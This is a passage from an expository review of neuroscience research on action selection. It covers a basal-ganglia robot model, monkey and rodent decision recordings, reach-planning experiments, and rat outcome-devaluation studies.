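Prescott and colleagues first tested the circuit without a robot, by making two actions compete at every combination of salience. With λ near 0.22, most contests ended with one action fully selected and the other not selected at all. At lower values, the circuit often selected the winner only partly, and at higher values it increasingly selected the loser as well. The circuit also persisted with its current action, because a feedback loop through the thalamus strengthened whichever action was winning. In the most extreme case, a rival needed 176% of the current action's salience to replace it.

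They then ran the cylinder-collecting robot for 90 trials of two minutes, five at each of 18 dopamine levels (λ). To succeed, the robot had to find a wall and follow it while its simulated fear was high, and later carry a cylinder to one of the lit corners that served as its nest. It succeeded in all 30 trials with λ between 0.20 and 0.28, and in none with λ at 0.12 or below.

With low dopamine, the robot moved slowly or not at all. At λ = 0.03 it stood still for an average of 38 seconds per trial, although its drives were strong enough to make it move. At λ = 0.12 it usually stopped picking up the cylinder before raising its gripper arm. Its sensors then registered the lowered arm as an obstacle, and it circled slowly until the trial ended.

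With high dopamine, losing actions still affected the robot's movements while the winning action was under way. For example, while the robot followed a wall, a weak command to seek cylinders pushed it off course. When its sensors no longer detected the wall, the salience of wall-following dropped sharply and the robot switched to another action. At λ values of 0.40 and 0.43, successful runs took an average of 21.3 bouts of action, when seven would have been enough. When Prescott and colleagues forced the losing actions' gates shut, the average fell to 9.2.

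The strength of the drives also mattered. At λ = 0.15, the robot did better when it took longer to find a cylinder, because its simulated hunger had time to grow and strengthen the bid to pick the cylinder up. At 0.40 and 0.43, it did better when it found one early, before strong bids began to interfere with each other. Animals show something like the first effect. Redgrave and colleagues note that when excessive basal ganglia output leaves an animal motionless, only especially salient stimuli can get it moving.

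The experiments show that a circuit of this kind can select actions for a body in a changing environment. They are weaker evidence that brains work this way. In the model, low dopamine slows movement because the selected action is only partly released, but movement would also slow if the basal ganglia only set its speed.

### What the selector receives

In one four-minute run at λ = 0.20, the robot first drove to a wall and followed it. As its simulated fear fell and its simulated hunger rose, it left the wall, found a cylinder, picked it up, carried it to a wall, followed the wall to a lit corner and put the cylinder down. It then made two more such trips, with a rest in between. An observer could easily have concluded that the robot's goal was to bring cylinders home. Prescott and colleagues write that its behaviour looks "integrated and purposeful".

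No part of the robot contains that plan. Each action changes the cues, and the new cues make the next action more salient. For example, an object in the gripper raises the salience of carrying, and a lit corner nearby then raises the salience of letting go. The selector receives only the five saliences. The robot reliably ends up with cylinders in its nest because of the weights its designers chose and the layout of the arena.

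An animal with such a selector may still have represented goals, because the selector takes in only the strength of each bid and does not limit how the rest of the brain computes that strength. A fish fleeing to a visible gap and a fish fleeing to a remembered refuge could produce equally strong bids, and the selector would release both actions in the same way. Researchers therefore have to study how an animal's brain produces the bids to find out whether the animal has a represented goal.

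### Choosing an action or hurrying the choice

The neuroscientists David Thura and Paul Cisek recorded activity in the basal ganglia while monkeys made decisions. The monkeys watched 15 tokens jump one at a time from a central circle to either of two targets, and had to guess which target would end up with more. They could reach for a target at any time, and the remaining tokens then jumped faster, so an early guess saved time but was more likely to be wrong. In 2017 Thura and Cisek concluded that the basal ganglia help bring about commitment to a choice in this task but do not determine what the monkey chooses.

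*Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions* (Thura, Cabana and colleagues, 2022) supports this with a larger analysis. It compared three areas of cortex with both parts of the globus pallidus, one of which is an output nucleus of the basal ganglia. Activity in the premotor and motor cortex shifted as the tokens favoured one target or the other, as would be expected of a region weighing the two reaches. Before the monkey committed itself, pallidal activity instead mainly tracked urgency, which rose as time passed and also depended on whether the block of trials was fast or slow. The team recorded far fewer cells in the pallidum than in the cortex, but the difference remained when they analysed equally small numbers from every region.

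In their model, a monkey commits to a target when the evidence for it, multiplied by urgency, reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 0.3, the evidence has to reach 0.6 early in a trial, when urgency is 0.5, but only 0.3 later, when urgency is 1.0. Urgency is the same for both targets, so it affects when the monkey chooses and how much evidence it needs, but does not favour either target.

These results count strongly against the idea that the basal ganglia compare the evidence for two reaches. They are less informative about a choice between feeding and fleeing, because both options in the tokens task were movements of the same arm. In Cisek's account of mammalian evolution, the basal ganglia select a kind of behaviour, and competition within the cortex selects the particular movement, which is the only choice the task tests.

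*Basal ganglia*, a chapter in the textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience*, describes a rat experiment that fits this division of labour. The rats heard a click, ran down a corridor, and then heard a tone that indicated whether food lay to the left or the right. Cells in the lower, inner part of the striatum fired at the click and around the time of the reward, but not at the tone. These cells may have helped the rats start running for food, but they did not seem to help them choose which way to turn.

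Other researchers emphasise vigour, or how quickly and energetically an animal moves. Carland, Thura and Cisek (2019), in *The Urge to Decide and Act*, propose that the same urgency signal affects both how soon an animal commits to an action and how vigorously it performs it. *A consistent vigor network in Parkinson's disease* (2026) notes that basal ganglia output can change the speed and size of a movement without necessarily changing which action the animal selects. This is harder to explain if the basal ganglia act as a pure switch than in the model of Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave, where a half-open gate slows the winning action. A graded gate can affect both selection and vigour, so the two are not strict alternatives.

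The textbook goes further and argues for "late selection", in which the basal ganglia adjust many movement pathways at once and circuits in the midbrain and spinal cord determine what the body does. In each half of a rat's brain, about 2.8 million striatal cells feed into only about 30,000 output cells. The textbook argues that 30,000 cells are enough to adjust many muscles separately, since even humans have only about 600 muscles. Theorists had previously taken the narrowing as a sign that the basal ganglia pick one action at a time.

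In some studies, damage to the basal ganglia disturbed animals' control of movements under way but did not stop them from starting movements. This is a problem for the idea that the basal ganglia act as a central switch, because losing that switch should make it hard to choose what to do. One textbook attributes the trouble people with Parkinson's disease have starting movements to an overactive brake, which a large lesion would remove along with the rest of the circuit.

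### Two pathways that are active together

In a simple version of the switch, the direct pathway would start an action and the indirect pathway would stop it. But neuroscientists found that both pathways become active when an animal starts to move. Some therefore suggested that the direct pathway releases the chosen action while the indirect pathway suppresses its competitors. Weakening the indirect pathway should improve choices if that pathway holds back the chosen action, but worsen them if it holds back competitors.

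In *Multiple dynamic interactions from basal ganglia direct and indirect pathways*, Li and Jin (2023) tested this in mice. Two levers withdrew from the cage and came back after either two or eight seconds. A mouse earned sugar water by pressing the left lever after the short wait and the right lever after the long one. Trained mice first waited by the left lever, then crossed to the right after about four seconds.

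During this wait, nearly half of the task-related output cells steadily reduced their firing and about a quarter steadily increased it. The difference in firing between the two groups closely matched how likely the mice were to choose the right lever after waits of different lengths. When Li and Jin swapped the levers' meanings, the cells reversed their patterns, so they were not simply keeping time.

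This seems to conflict with the monkey recordings, in which pallidal activity did not reflect the evidence during deliberation. The difference may be because the mice walked from one lever to the other as their choice changed, whereas the monkeys decided before they reached. The mouse cells might therefore have been guiding a movement already under way. Li and Jin argue that position alone cannot explain the firing, because it differed between correct and incorrect trials even when the mice were on the same side. The cells could still have helped control the movement itself.

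Li and Jin weakened the indirect pathway in two ways, and the results supported different theories. Killing the pathway's cells made the mice choose less accurately after short and long waits, as expected if the pathway suppresses competitors. But using light to silence the cells for one second just before the levers returned made the mice choose more accurately, and exciting the cells in the same way made the mice less accurate. The last two results would be expected if the pathway holds back the chosen action.

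Li and Jin responded with a model that has two groups of indirect-pathway cells. One group suppresses competing actions, the other suppresses the chosen action, and the first can inhibit the second. The model reproduces their results, but they designed it with those results in mind. They also inferred the two groups instead of identifying them in the brain.

Other experiments also suggest that the indirect pathway has more than one effect, which doesn't fit a division of the two pathways into "go" and "stop". *Action suppression reveals opponent parallel control via striatal circuits* (2022) found that both pathways were active when mice moved, but that they worked against each other when the mice had to hold back an action. In *The External Globus Pallidus is a Basal Ganglia Output Hub* (2026), stimulating indirect-pathway cells in the striatum made animals walk. *Striatal ensembles specify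 and control granular forelimb actions* (2025) found that small groups of cells in either pathway controlled particular forelimb actions as they unfolded.

### Does the output work by disinhibition?

Researchers now also dispute the last step of the model, in which a pause in the output releases a movement. *Dynamic basal ganglia output signals license and suppress forelimb movements* (Falasconi, Kanodia and Arber, 2025) reports such pauses in mice. Single output cells paused for specific forelimb movements, and different cells changed their firing at different moments, so together they covered the whole task. The University of Basel's *A switchboard with precision* calls this a far finer code than a general "go" or "stop". The result supports release by disinhibition, but the released units look more like parts of a reach than whole behaviours such as feeding.

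Ruan and Yin (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Basal ganglia output dynamically controls skilled forelimb kinematics in real time*. Their mice reached through a slit for drops of water while the researchers measured activity in the substantia nigra pars reticulata, the main output nucleus in rodents. Overall activity there rose during the reach. Silencing the nucleus with light suppressed reaching, and silencing it for only 12.5 milliseconds could abort a reach in progress. Exciting the nucleus made the mice reach faster.

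The central-switch model can accommodate some of this. It predicts that output falls in the winning channel and may rise in all the others. Suppose ten channels each have a resting output of 0.20. If the winner's output falls to 0.01 and the other nine rise to 0.25, the average rises to about 0.23. A rise in overall activity could therefore hide the pause that releases the action. The model also predicts that silencing the whole nucleus would open every gate at once and make many competing movements interfere with each other, so the loss of a skilled reach is not very surprising.

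The faster reaches are much harder to explain. Extra output should partly close the gates and slow the animal down, but Ruan and Yin saw the reverse, both when they excited the cells with light and when they excited them more broadly through a drug-activated receptor. They speculate that the output helps keep a motor command stable while the animal carries it out. They also acknowledge that another group recently found that exciting the same nucleus impaired reaching, so their result needs to be replicated before it can count decisively against the model.

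Mark Humphries, who helped build the robot's circuit, has also moved away from disinhibition. In *The Computational Bottleneck of Basal Ganglia Output* (2025), he argues that output cells act as adjustable weights that shape the response of the brain regions they inhibit. On this account, the output should rise as often as the task requires, and pauses have no special status. *Abstract Representation of Movement Parameters in Basal Ganglia Output* (2026) found that output cells in rats track position and velocity on a scale that adjusts to the task, which also favours a continuous role.

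*Subcortical Contribution to the Role of the Basal Ganglia in Action Selection* (Coizet and Ambroggi, 2024) still describes a role in selection as "widely accepted". The newer results have not overturned that view, but they make it hard to defend the idea that the basal ganglia simply switch whole actions on and off. Most of these results come from animals trained to reach, press levers or make other practised movements, whereas Redgrave and colleagues were mainly concerned with conflicts such as feeding against fleeing. The results may not apply to such conflicts, because the basal ganglia may handle practised movements differently. Neuroscience News' *Basal Ganglia Switches Neural Codes for Learned vs. Innate Skills* reports a Harvard study in which the basal ganglia of rats used one pattern of activity for a learned movement and another for natural movements.

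## Does the cortex choose among actions or among outcomes?

The recordings by Thura and colleagues suggest that when a monkey chooses between two reaches, its cortex does much of the comparing. Neuroscientists disagree about what the cortex compares. Paul Cisek thinks it usually compares actions, such as reaching left and reaching right. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa thinks that in many choices it compares goods, such as grape juice and apple juice, and only then selects a movement to get the chosen one. To compare juices, a brain has to represent them separately from the movements that obtain them, as an animal with a represented goal would, whereas a brain that compares movements might not represent the juices at all.

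### Deciding first or preparing several actions at once

Both theories depart from or refine an older picture in which the brain perceives the world, decides what to do, plans a movement and then makes it. Cisek and Kalaska (2010), in *Neural Mechanisms for Interacting with a World Full of Action Choices*, trace this picture to psychologists who wanted to explain abstract problem solving, such as playing chess. It fits someone answering an email, who reads, thinks and then types. It also implies that the motor system prepares only one movement, because the decision is made before planning starts.

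Cisek and Kalaska argue that recordings from monkeys don't fit this sequence. When a monkey searches a display for a target, cells in the frontal eye fields, which help control eye movements, respond at first to every conspicuous item and later only to the one the monkey selects. Signals related to eye-movement decisions also appear in the superior colliculus, which is only two synapses away from the neurons that move the eye. Some cells first reflect the evidence for a choice and then the direction of the movement the monkey makes to report it.

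Cisek's alternative, the affordance competition hypothesis, is that the brain uses what the animal perceives to prepare several available actions in parallel, and that these compete while other signals, such as expected reward, bias the competition. Cisek and Pastor-Bernier (2014), in *On the challenges and mechanisms of embodied decisions*, give the example of a mouse running towards an obstacle. From far away it can run straight ahead and still be able to pass on either side. As it gets closer, the straight path becomes worse and the mouse has to go left or right. Its options, and how good each one is, change as it runs, so they argue that it must prepare, evaluate and select actions at the same time. However, a serial system that repeated its cycle quickly enough might also manage this, so the evidence for the hypothesis has to come from the brain.

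### Two reaches in the premotor cortex

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that Cisek and John Kalaska reported in *Neural correlates of reaching decisions in dorsal premotor cortex* (2005). The dorsal premotor cortex lies just in front of the primary motor cortex, and many of its cells become active while a monkey prepares to reach. Each cell fires most for reaches in one direction, called its preferred direction.

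The monkey saw two possible targets in opposite directions, each a different colour, and had to remember where they were until a coloured cue at the centre showed which one was correct. Before this cue, 43% of the direction-tuned cells that took part in the task fired if either target lay near their preferred direction. Across the population, this produced two sustained signals, one for each reach. After the cue, the signal for the correct target grew and the other fell. The population's activity also predicted which way the monkey would reach, even when the monkey was about to make a mistake.

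In this task the monkey reaches in the direction of the target, so the two signals could represent places it had seen instead of movements it was preparing. *Differential Recruitment of Parietal Cortex during Spatial and Non-spatial Reach Planning* favours a similar interpretation of human brain-imaging results. A monkey experiment by Klaes and colleagues makes this less likely as a general explanation. According to *Bounded rational decision-making models suggest capacity-limited concurrent motor planning*, the monkeys did not know which of two rules for turning a stimulus into a movement would apply, and cells in their frontal and parietal reach areas represented both of the resulting movements.

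### How the competition model works

Cisek turned the hypothesis into a computer model, which he published in 2006 and developed further in 2007. It works roughly as follows:

1. Each model cell has a preferred direction. A target excites the cells that prefer directions near it, which produces a "hill" of activity. Two targets produce two hills.
2. Cells with similar preferred directions excite each other, and cells with opposite ones inhibit each other.
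3. Inputs from elsewhere, such as prefrontal cells that respond to the colour cue, add to one hill.
4. While both hills are low, they can coexist. Once one of them grows past a threshold, it suppresses the other.
5. After a signal to go, the model reaches in the direction of the surviving hill.

A toy version with only two directions shows why the threshold matters. Suppose that activity affects other cells only by the amount it exceeds 0.5, and call that excess f. At equilibrium:

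*left = input to left + 0.5 × f(left) − f(right)*

*right = input to right + 0.5 × f(right) − f(left)*

If each target provides an input of 0.4, neither side reaches the threshold and both stay at 0.4, so the model holds two potential reaches. If the cue then adds 0.3 to the left side's input, activity there climbs to 0.9. The excess over the threshold, 0.4, cancels the right side's input, so activity there drops to 0. Cisek and Kalaska recorded this pattern.

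The full model also predicts that when targets are close together, the reach will start out between them, because their hills overlap and merge into one.

As with the bids in the basal ganglia model, the competition works the same way wherever the extra 0.3 comes from. The source could be a colour rule, a forecast of juice or a stored value for reaching left, so evidence that actions compete is not evidence against represented goals.

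### Choosing a juice before a movement

In a 2006 experiment, Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad had monkeys choose between juices in varying amounts. Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex and neuroeconomics* (2007) gives the example of a monkey that prefers grape juice to apple juice but picks each half the time when offered one unit of grape or three of apple, which means that it values a unit of grape as much as three of apple.

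The researchers recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* lists three groups of cells that such studies have found there. Some encode the value of one good on offer, others encode the value of the good the monkey chooses, and others encode which good it chooses. A cell that encodes the value of grape juice encodes it the same way whatever the alternative is. This helps keep preferences consistent, since a monkey that gives each juice a fixed value cannot prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

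In Padoa-Schioppa's good-based model, the brain compares these values and chooses a good before it chooses a movement. To test this, the monkey has to see the goods before it can know which movement will obtain them. Cai and Padoa-Schioppa (2019) arranged this in *Neuronal evidence for good-based economic decisions under variable action costs*, where a monkey chose between two juices by moving its eyes. Two sets of symbols, one for each juice, appeared for a second. Their colour showed the type of juice, their number showed the amount, and their shape showed whether the eye movement would have to be short or long. After another second, two coloured dots showed where to look for each juice.

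The monkeys slightly preferred short movements. Cai and Padoa-Schioppa expressed this by adding a bonus, ξ, to the value of the low-effort offer:

*value of A = ρ × (amount of A) + ξ if A needs only a short movement*

*value of B = (amount of B) + ξ if B needs only a short movement*

Here ρ is the value of one unit of A, measured in units of B. The typical bonus was 0.17 units of B for one monkey and 0.33 for the other. Suppose ρ is 3 and the monkey with the 0.33 bonus can have either one unit of A or three of B. It will tend to take whichever needs the shorter movement, because the bonus raises that option's value to 3.33, compared with 3 for the other.

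Some orbitofrontal cells indicated the chosen juice well before the dots appeared, when the monkey could not yet have planned where to look. Of 786 cells, 35% varied with the offers and only 8% with the location of the chosen dot. The monkeys had even weighed effort, which is a property of the action, before they could plan a particular movement. However, the researchers left out sessions in which a monkey clearly favoured dots on one side, because location then affected the choice. The task also made it impossible to choose a movement early, so the results show that monkeys can choose among goods, but not that they always do so when a movement is available.

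*Sequential selection of economic good and action in medial frontal cortex* (Chen and Stuphorn, 2015) comes closer to answering that question. Monkeys chose between gambles by looking at one. Cells in the supplementary eye field, another area involved in eye movements, encoded the chosen gamble about 100 milliseconds before the eye movement that would obtain it.

Intervention studies have given less consistent results. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* reports that electrically stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex in monkeys affects their choices, and Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, extend this evidence to the comparison of values. But Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, found that silencing the inner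 part of the region did not change rats' choices, just as silencing the outer part had not in the team's earlier study. The silencing did disrupt another task, so the method was working.

Supporters of the view that actions compete also cite intervention experiments. *Dynamic Integration of Value Information into a Common Probability Currency* points to studies in which temporarily inactivating the superior colliculus or a parietal area involved in eye movements changed what animals chose. These areas may take part in the decision, but the animals might instead have avoided options that had become harder to look at.

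### One plan at a time?

Dekleva, Kording and Miller (2018) also challenge the recordings of two simultaneous reach signals. In *Single reach plans in dorsal premotor cortex during a two-target task*, they argue that Cisek and Kalaska could have created the appearance of two plans by averaging the activity of cells over many trials. Suppose a monkey nearly always starts by planning to reach right and switches if the cue points left. Cells that prefer right would then fire before the cue whichever target turned out to be correct. Cisek and Kalaska had checked for guessing, but their check worked only if the monkey guessed both targets about equally often. When Dekleva and colleagues simulated a monkey that made one plan at a time and strongly preferred one target, the check wrongly indicated two plans.

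They then recorded 108 to 154 cells at once in each session, so they could estimate a monkey's plan at each moment without averaging over trials. Two targets appeared on opposite sides and vanished, and then one reappeared to show which was correct. They measured how closely the activity before this cue resembled a mixture of two plans. In simulations of two plans, 84% of the activity for one monkey and 87% for the other exceeded their cut-off. In the real recordings, only 6% and 3% did, close to the 3% and 1% on trials with a single target. Yet when they averaged the same recordings over trials, they too seemed to find two plans.

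The monkeys favoured one target of each pair about 75% of the time in their early plans. On trials where the cue never came, the early plan predicted well where they reached. In more than 90% of their errors, they either kept their first plan despite the cue or returned to it after briefly switching.

This is a strong reason to distrust averaged recordings as proof of parallel plans, but it doesn't show that Cisek and Kalaska's monkeys made only one plan. Dekleva and colleagues acknowledge that their task put little pressure on memory or time, which may have encouraged a simpler strategy, and that longer training might produce two plans. A single plan could also result from competition between actions. In the toy model, if each target provided an input of 0.6 instead of 0.4, a tiny lead would grow without any cue until one side stood at 0.7 and the other at 0.4, so one side would already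 be ahead by the time anyone measured them.

Other evidence suggests that a losing action can stay partly active. In an earlier study by Dekleva's group, *Uncertainty leads to persistent effects on reach representations in dorsal premotor cortex*, premotor cells for the direction the monkey did not choose were more active when the correct direction was more uncertain. *Competition between movement plans increases motor variability* (Oostwoud Wijdenes, Ivry and Bays, 2016) finds that a movement plan was more variable when people prepared it alongside another, and suggests that the plans share a limited neural resource.

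### Reaches that start between two targets

Reaching experiments offer less straightforward evidence for parallel plans than they once seemed to. When people have to start reaching before they know which of two targets is correct, they often aim between them. Many researchers took this to mean that the brain prepares a reach to each target and averages the two, much as Cisek's model merges two hills. But aiming between the targets is also a sensible way to keep both options open.

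Flanagan Lab's *Decision-making in action* describes an experiment meant to test whether the brain averages movements or target positions. The researchers placed an obstacle that blocked the direct reach to the right-hand target but not a reach straight ahead. People's initial reaches shifted to the left. Averaging prepared movements would produce this shift, because the reach to the right-hand target had to bend round the obstacle. Wong and Haith (2017) reply in *Motor planning flexibly optimizes performance under uncertainty about task goals* that a single sensible plan would shift the same way, because reaching the blocked target takes more effort and risks a collision.

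Wong and Haith instead varied how fast people had to reach. A slow reach leaves time to change course, so aiming between the targets should help most when people move slowly. At slower initial speeds, people aimed in between 75.6% of the time, and those reaches succeeded more often than direct ones (74.5% against 48.3%). At faster speeds, people aimed in between only 15.7% of the time, and those reaches succeeded less often than direct ones (34.9% against 44.7%). If people averaged the two reaches automatically, we would not expect speed to change how often they aimed in between.

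Alhussein and Smith (2021), in *Motor planning under uncertainty*, designed experiments in which averaging and a single optimised plan would produce opposite results. In one, 16 people reached for targets while holding a robotic handle that pushed their hand sideways. The handle pushed one way on reaches to a central target and the opposite way on reaches to targets on the left and right, and the participants learned to push back. They then saw the left and right targets together, without knowing which was correct, and started towards the middle. They pushed back as they had learned to for the central target, whereas averaging the two side reaches would have made them push back as they had learned to for the side targets. On a scale from −1 for averaging to +1 for a single optimised plan, their forces scored 0.77, or 1.0 after a correction for variation in where they aimed.

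In the other experiment, a small obstacle blocked the direct path to the left target, and the 26 participants went round its left side when that was the only target. Averaging this reach with one to the right target predicts that people facing both targets will veer left, towards the obstacle. Alhussein and Smith's model of a single plan instead balances heading straight between the targets against keeping clear of the obstacle, whose edge was 15° from the straight-ahead path:

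*shift away from obstacle = ½ × 0° + ½ × (preferred margin − 15°)*

Someone who prefers a margin of 20° should shift by 2.5°. On average, participants shifted 2.7° away from the obstacle.

These experiments make a strong case against averaging as the general explanation for in-between reaches. They are weaker evidence on whether the brain prepares several actions before settling on one. *Action plan co-optimization reveals the parallel encoding of competing reach movements* tested this differently, using a target that people could reach by rotating the wrist in either direction. People tended to prepare whichever rotation also suited the other possible target, and they moved sooner and faster when the rotations for the two targets matched. The paper's interpretation is that two plans adjusted to each other, but someone preparing a single plan for an uncertain target might also choose a wrist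 position that suited both.

Wong and Haith propose that the brain considers several goals in parallel but prepares a single movement. If so, it represents the possible targets separately from the movement. But a target here is a place for the hand to go, not an outcome such as juice. People's good performance also does not show that they predicted the result of each reach, because practice could have taught them which kind of reach worked at which speed by strengthening the ones that succeeded.

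### When the choice of a good comes apart from the choice of an action

The recordings conflict less than the theories do, because the tasks gave the animals different information when they chose. In Cisek and Kalaska's task, the monkey knew both possible movements before it learned which one would be rewarded, whereas in Cai and Padoa-Schioppa's, it knew what each juice was worth before it could know which movement would select it. Wang, Montanède and colleagues (2019) found in *Macaque dorsal premotor cortex exhibits decision-related activity* that decision-related signals appeared in the premotor cortex only when the monkeys knew which response went with which stimulus. An area that prepares reaches may therefore take part in a decision only once there are specific reaches to prepare.

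Cisek and Pastor-Bernier accept that activity in the orbitofrontal cortex behaves very much like an abstract representation of value. But they object that choices between two goods are rare in the wild, as Cisek and Hayden also argue, whereas animals always have several possible actions. This is a reason to expect competition between actions to be older and more common, but it doesn't weaken the evidence that monkeys can choose a juice before choosing an action.

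The orbitofrontal code also varies with the task and the species. Cai and Padoa-Schioppa found some cells that tracked the low-effort or high-effort offer instead of a particular juice. In another experiment they cite, only location distinguished the options, and some cells' signals for the chosen option looked just like signals for its location. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, found the same three groups of cells in mice as in monkeys, but the mouse cells represented options by location. Silencing the area severely disrupted the mice's choices, so a brain region can evidently be essential for choosing between juices even when it represents them by location.

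The monkey recordings are therefore good evidence that a brain can represent its choice separately from the action needed to get it, at least when the task separates the two. They are weaker evidence that the cells represent the juice itself. Each colour always meant the same juice, so a cell that tracked the chosen colour and its learned value would have behaved much the same. To tell the two apart, an experimenter could make one juice unappealing without showing the monkey its colour again until the test, and check whether the monkey's choices changed immediately.

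## When does an animal act for an outcome and when from habit?

Psychologists have an established test of whether an animal is acting for an outcome or from habit, called outcome devaluation. Rats often stop working for a reward after the experimenter has made it unappealing in another setting, which is the best evidence that some animals choose actions using a representation of the outcome. After long practice, rats may keep working for the reward anyway, and psychologists call that behaviour a habit.

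### Pellets that made rats ill

Adams and Dickinson published the first result of this kind in 1981, as Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) recount in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Then, with no lever present, one group ate pellets and received an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. After several such pairings, these rats ate fewer pellets. A comparison group had the same pellets and illness, but at separate times. When both groups got the lever back, the rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed it less.

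Pressing the lever delivered nothing during this final test, which psychologists call testing "in extinction". If pellets had arrived, the rats could have learned during the test that pressing led to something nasty. No rat had ever pressed the lever and then received a bad pellet, so nothing had lowered any stored value for pressing. The rats had to combine two facts they had learned separately: that pressing brings pellets, and that pellets are now bad.

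In 1996, Dickinson and colleagues addressed the possibility that the rats had avoided the lever only because it reminded them of pellets. They gave rats a single pole, which earned one food when the rats pushed it left and another when they pushed it right. After the experimenters devalued one food, the rats pushed less in the direction that had earned it. Both foods went with the same pole, so the rats must have linked each food to a movement.

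### Food that comes anyway

An action can also stop being worthwhile because its outcome no longer depends on it. Suppose that in any given second a press has a 5% chance of producing a pellet, and that pellets never arrive otherwise. The contingency between pressing and pellets is

*ΔP = P(pellet | press) − P(pellet | no press) = 0.05 − 0 = 0.05*

In a contingency degradation test, the experimenter adds free pellets, for example with a 5% chance in every second without a press. ΔP falls to zero, although a press is followed by a pellet as often as before. A rat that only strengthened whatever came before a reward would keep pressing.

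In 1998, Balleine and Dickinson reported an experiment in which rats had two actions that earned different foods. When one of the foods also started to arrive without the rats doing anything, they cut back mainly on the action that had earned it. The free food interrupted both actions equally, so a general disturbance cannot explain the difference.

### Practice and brain damage

Adams found in 1982 that after enough practice, rats kept pressing a lever for food even when the food had become unappealing. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after the pellets were devalued in this way, but rats that had earned 500 did not.

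Damage to different parts of the brain can remove one kind of control and spare the other. In Killcross and Coutureau (2003), rats with damage to the prelimbic area of the medial prefrontal cortex kept working for a devalued food even after little training. Rats with damage to the neighbouring infralimbic area still worked less for such food after long training, when intact rats no longer did. Yin, Knowlton and Balleine found a similar division in the striatum in 2004 and 2005. Rats with damage to its dorsomedial part ignored devaluation, while rats with damage to its dorsolateral part stayed sensitive to it after training that normally produces a habit. *Learning, Reward, and Decision Making* (O'Doherty, Cockburn and Pauli) describes the neural systems behind the two kinds of control as at least partly distinct.

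These lesions are strong evidence for two kinds of control, because after each one the rat can still press the lever, and only what the pressing depends on has changed. Both systems run through the striatum, so the gating circuit of the basal ganglia seems to serve both habits and outcome-based choices. We would expect this if the circuit receives only the strength of each bid.

### What a rat has to taste first

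An animal can know that an action produces sugar without knowing that it would now dislike the sugar. Balleine and Dickinson trained thirsty rats to press for sugar solution in a single session and then made them ill once. In a later test without sugar, the rats pressed less only if they had tasted the sugar again in the meantime and found it unpleasant. In an experiment by Robert Rescorla, however, rats cut back without tasting anything again.

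Balleine and colleagues think that the distance between the action and the reward explains the conflict. In their 2005 experiments, thirsty rats had to perform two actions in a fixed order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar solution. Some rats received lithium chloride, which made them ill, straight after the session. Others received it six hours later, when the illness did not put them off the sugar. The next day, the rats that had fallen ill straight away performed the second action less than the others, but performed the first just as often. In a further experiment, every rat fell ill straight away and half then tasted the sugar again. Tasting it again reduced the first action and had no effect on the second.

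*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, an essay on the neuroscience of motivation, describes a similar experience Dickinson had on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon and was sick that evening from too much wine. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for more watermelon, and he felt nausea only when he got close to the stalls.

So an animal can represent an outcome and still pursue it after it has stopped being good. In these experiments, the animal stored a value for a distant outcome, and that value changed when the animal met the outcome again. The taste area of the rat's insular cortex seems to help store this value. *The effect of lesions of the insular cortex on instrumental conditioning* (2000) reports that damage to this area weakened the effect of devaluation when rats were tested without food, but not when they could taste the food as they worked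 for it.

### The salt-starved rats

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, found a case in which rats needed no new taste. A metal lever slid into the cage with a sound, and then a tube squirted salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. Sugar solution followed a lever on the opposite wall, and nothing followed a third lever. The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

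After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the 12 rats with two drugs that mimic a severe salt shortage, a state the animals had never experienced. They then presented the levers without the solutions. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change. Several days later, when their sodium levels had recovered, the salt lever attracted them much less.

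A stored value cannot explain this, because everything the rats had experienced after that lever was unpleasant. Robinson and Berridge use a model in which the body's state adjusts the learned value. Leaving out rewards that come later, it amounts to

*present pull of a cue = learned value + log κ*

where κ is 1 in the normal state and rises with salt appetite. If the learned value is −2 and κ rises to 20, the pull becomes −2 + 3 = +1. But if κ applied to every cue, the third lever would have gone from 0 to +3, and the rats went on ignoring it. The adjustment must therefore apply to salt in particular, which is possible only if the rats had learned that this lever went with a salty taste as well as that it went with something bad.

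That is good evidence that a cue can call up a specific outcome, but much weaker evidence that the rats were acting to get salt, because nibbling the lever had never produced any. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, class the behaviour as Pavlovian, meaning that the cue triggers it whatever effect it has. They think the rats would probably have approached the sugar lever even if doing so had meant losing sugar. A learned link from lever to salt, together with an inborn tendency to approach signs of salt when the body lacks it, would be enough to produce the behaviour. In Cisek's terms, the impetus for approach would be salt shortage with a sign of salt in view.

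An earlier experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas (1983) supports this reading. In the essay on incentive learning's simplified description, rats lived with two doors, one hiding salt water and the other plain water. For some rats, pressing a lever opened the salt door and the other door opened by itself. For the rest it was the other way round. The experimenters then made all the rats salt-hungry and sealed the doors. Salt hunger made the rats press more, but both groups pressed equally often, even though pressing had brought salt to only one of them. The rats seem to have been excited by a place they associated with salt, and to have pressed the lever because it was there.

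In *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats*, rats drank salt solution in one compartment and water in another. When they later lacked sodium, they preferred the salt compartment, although it was empty. This preference would normally have led them to salt, but it doesn't show that they went there to get it. They would have made the same choice if they were attracted to a place they associated with salt.

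The essay also raises a simpler possibility, though it does not favour it. The rats may at times have been slightly short of salt while growing up, and learned from their ordinary feed that salty things are good at such times. The lever experiment alone cannot rule this out.

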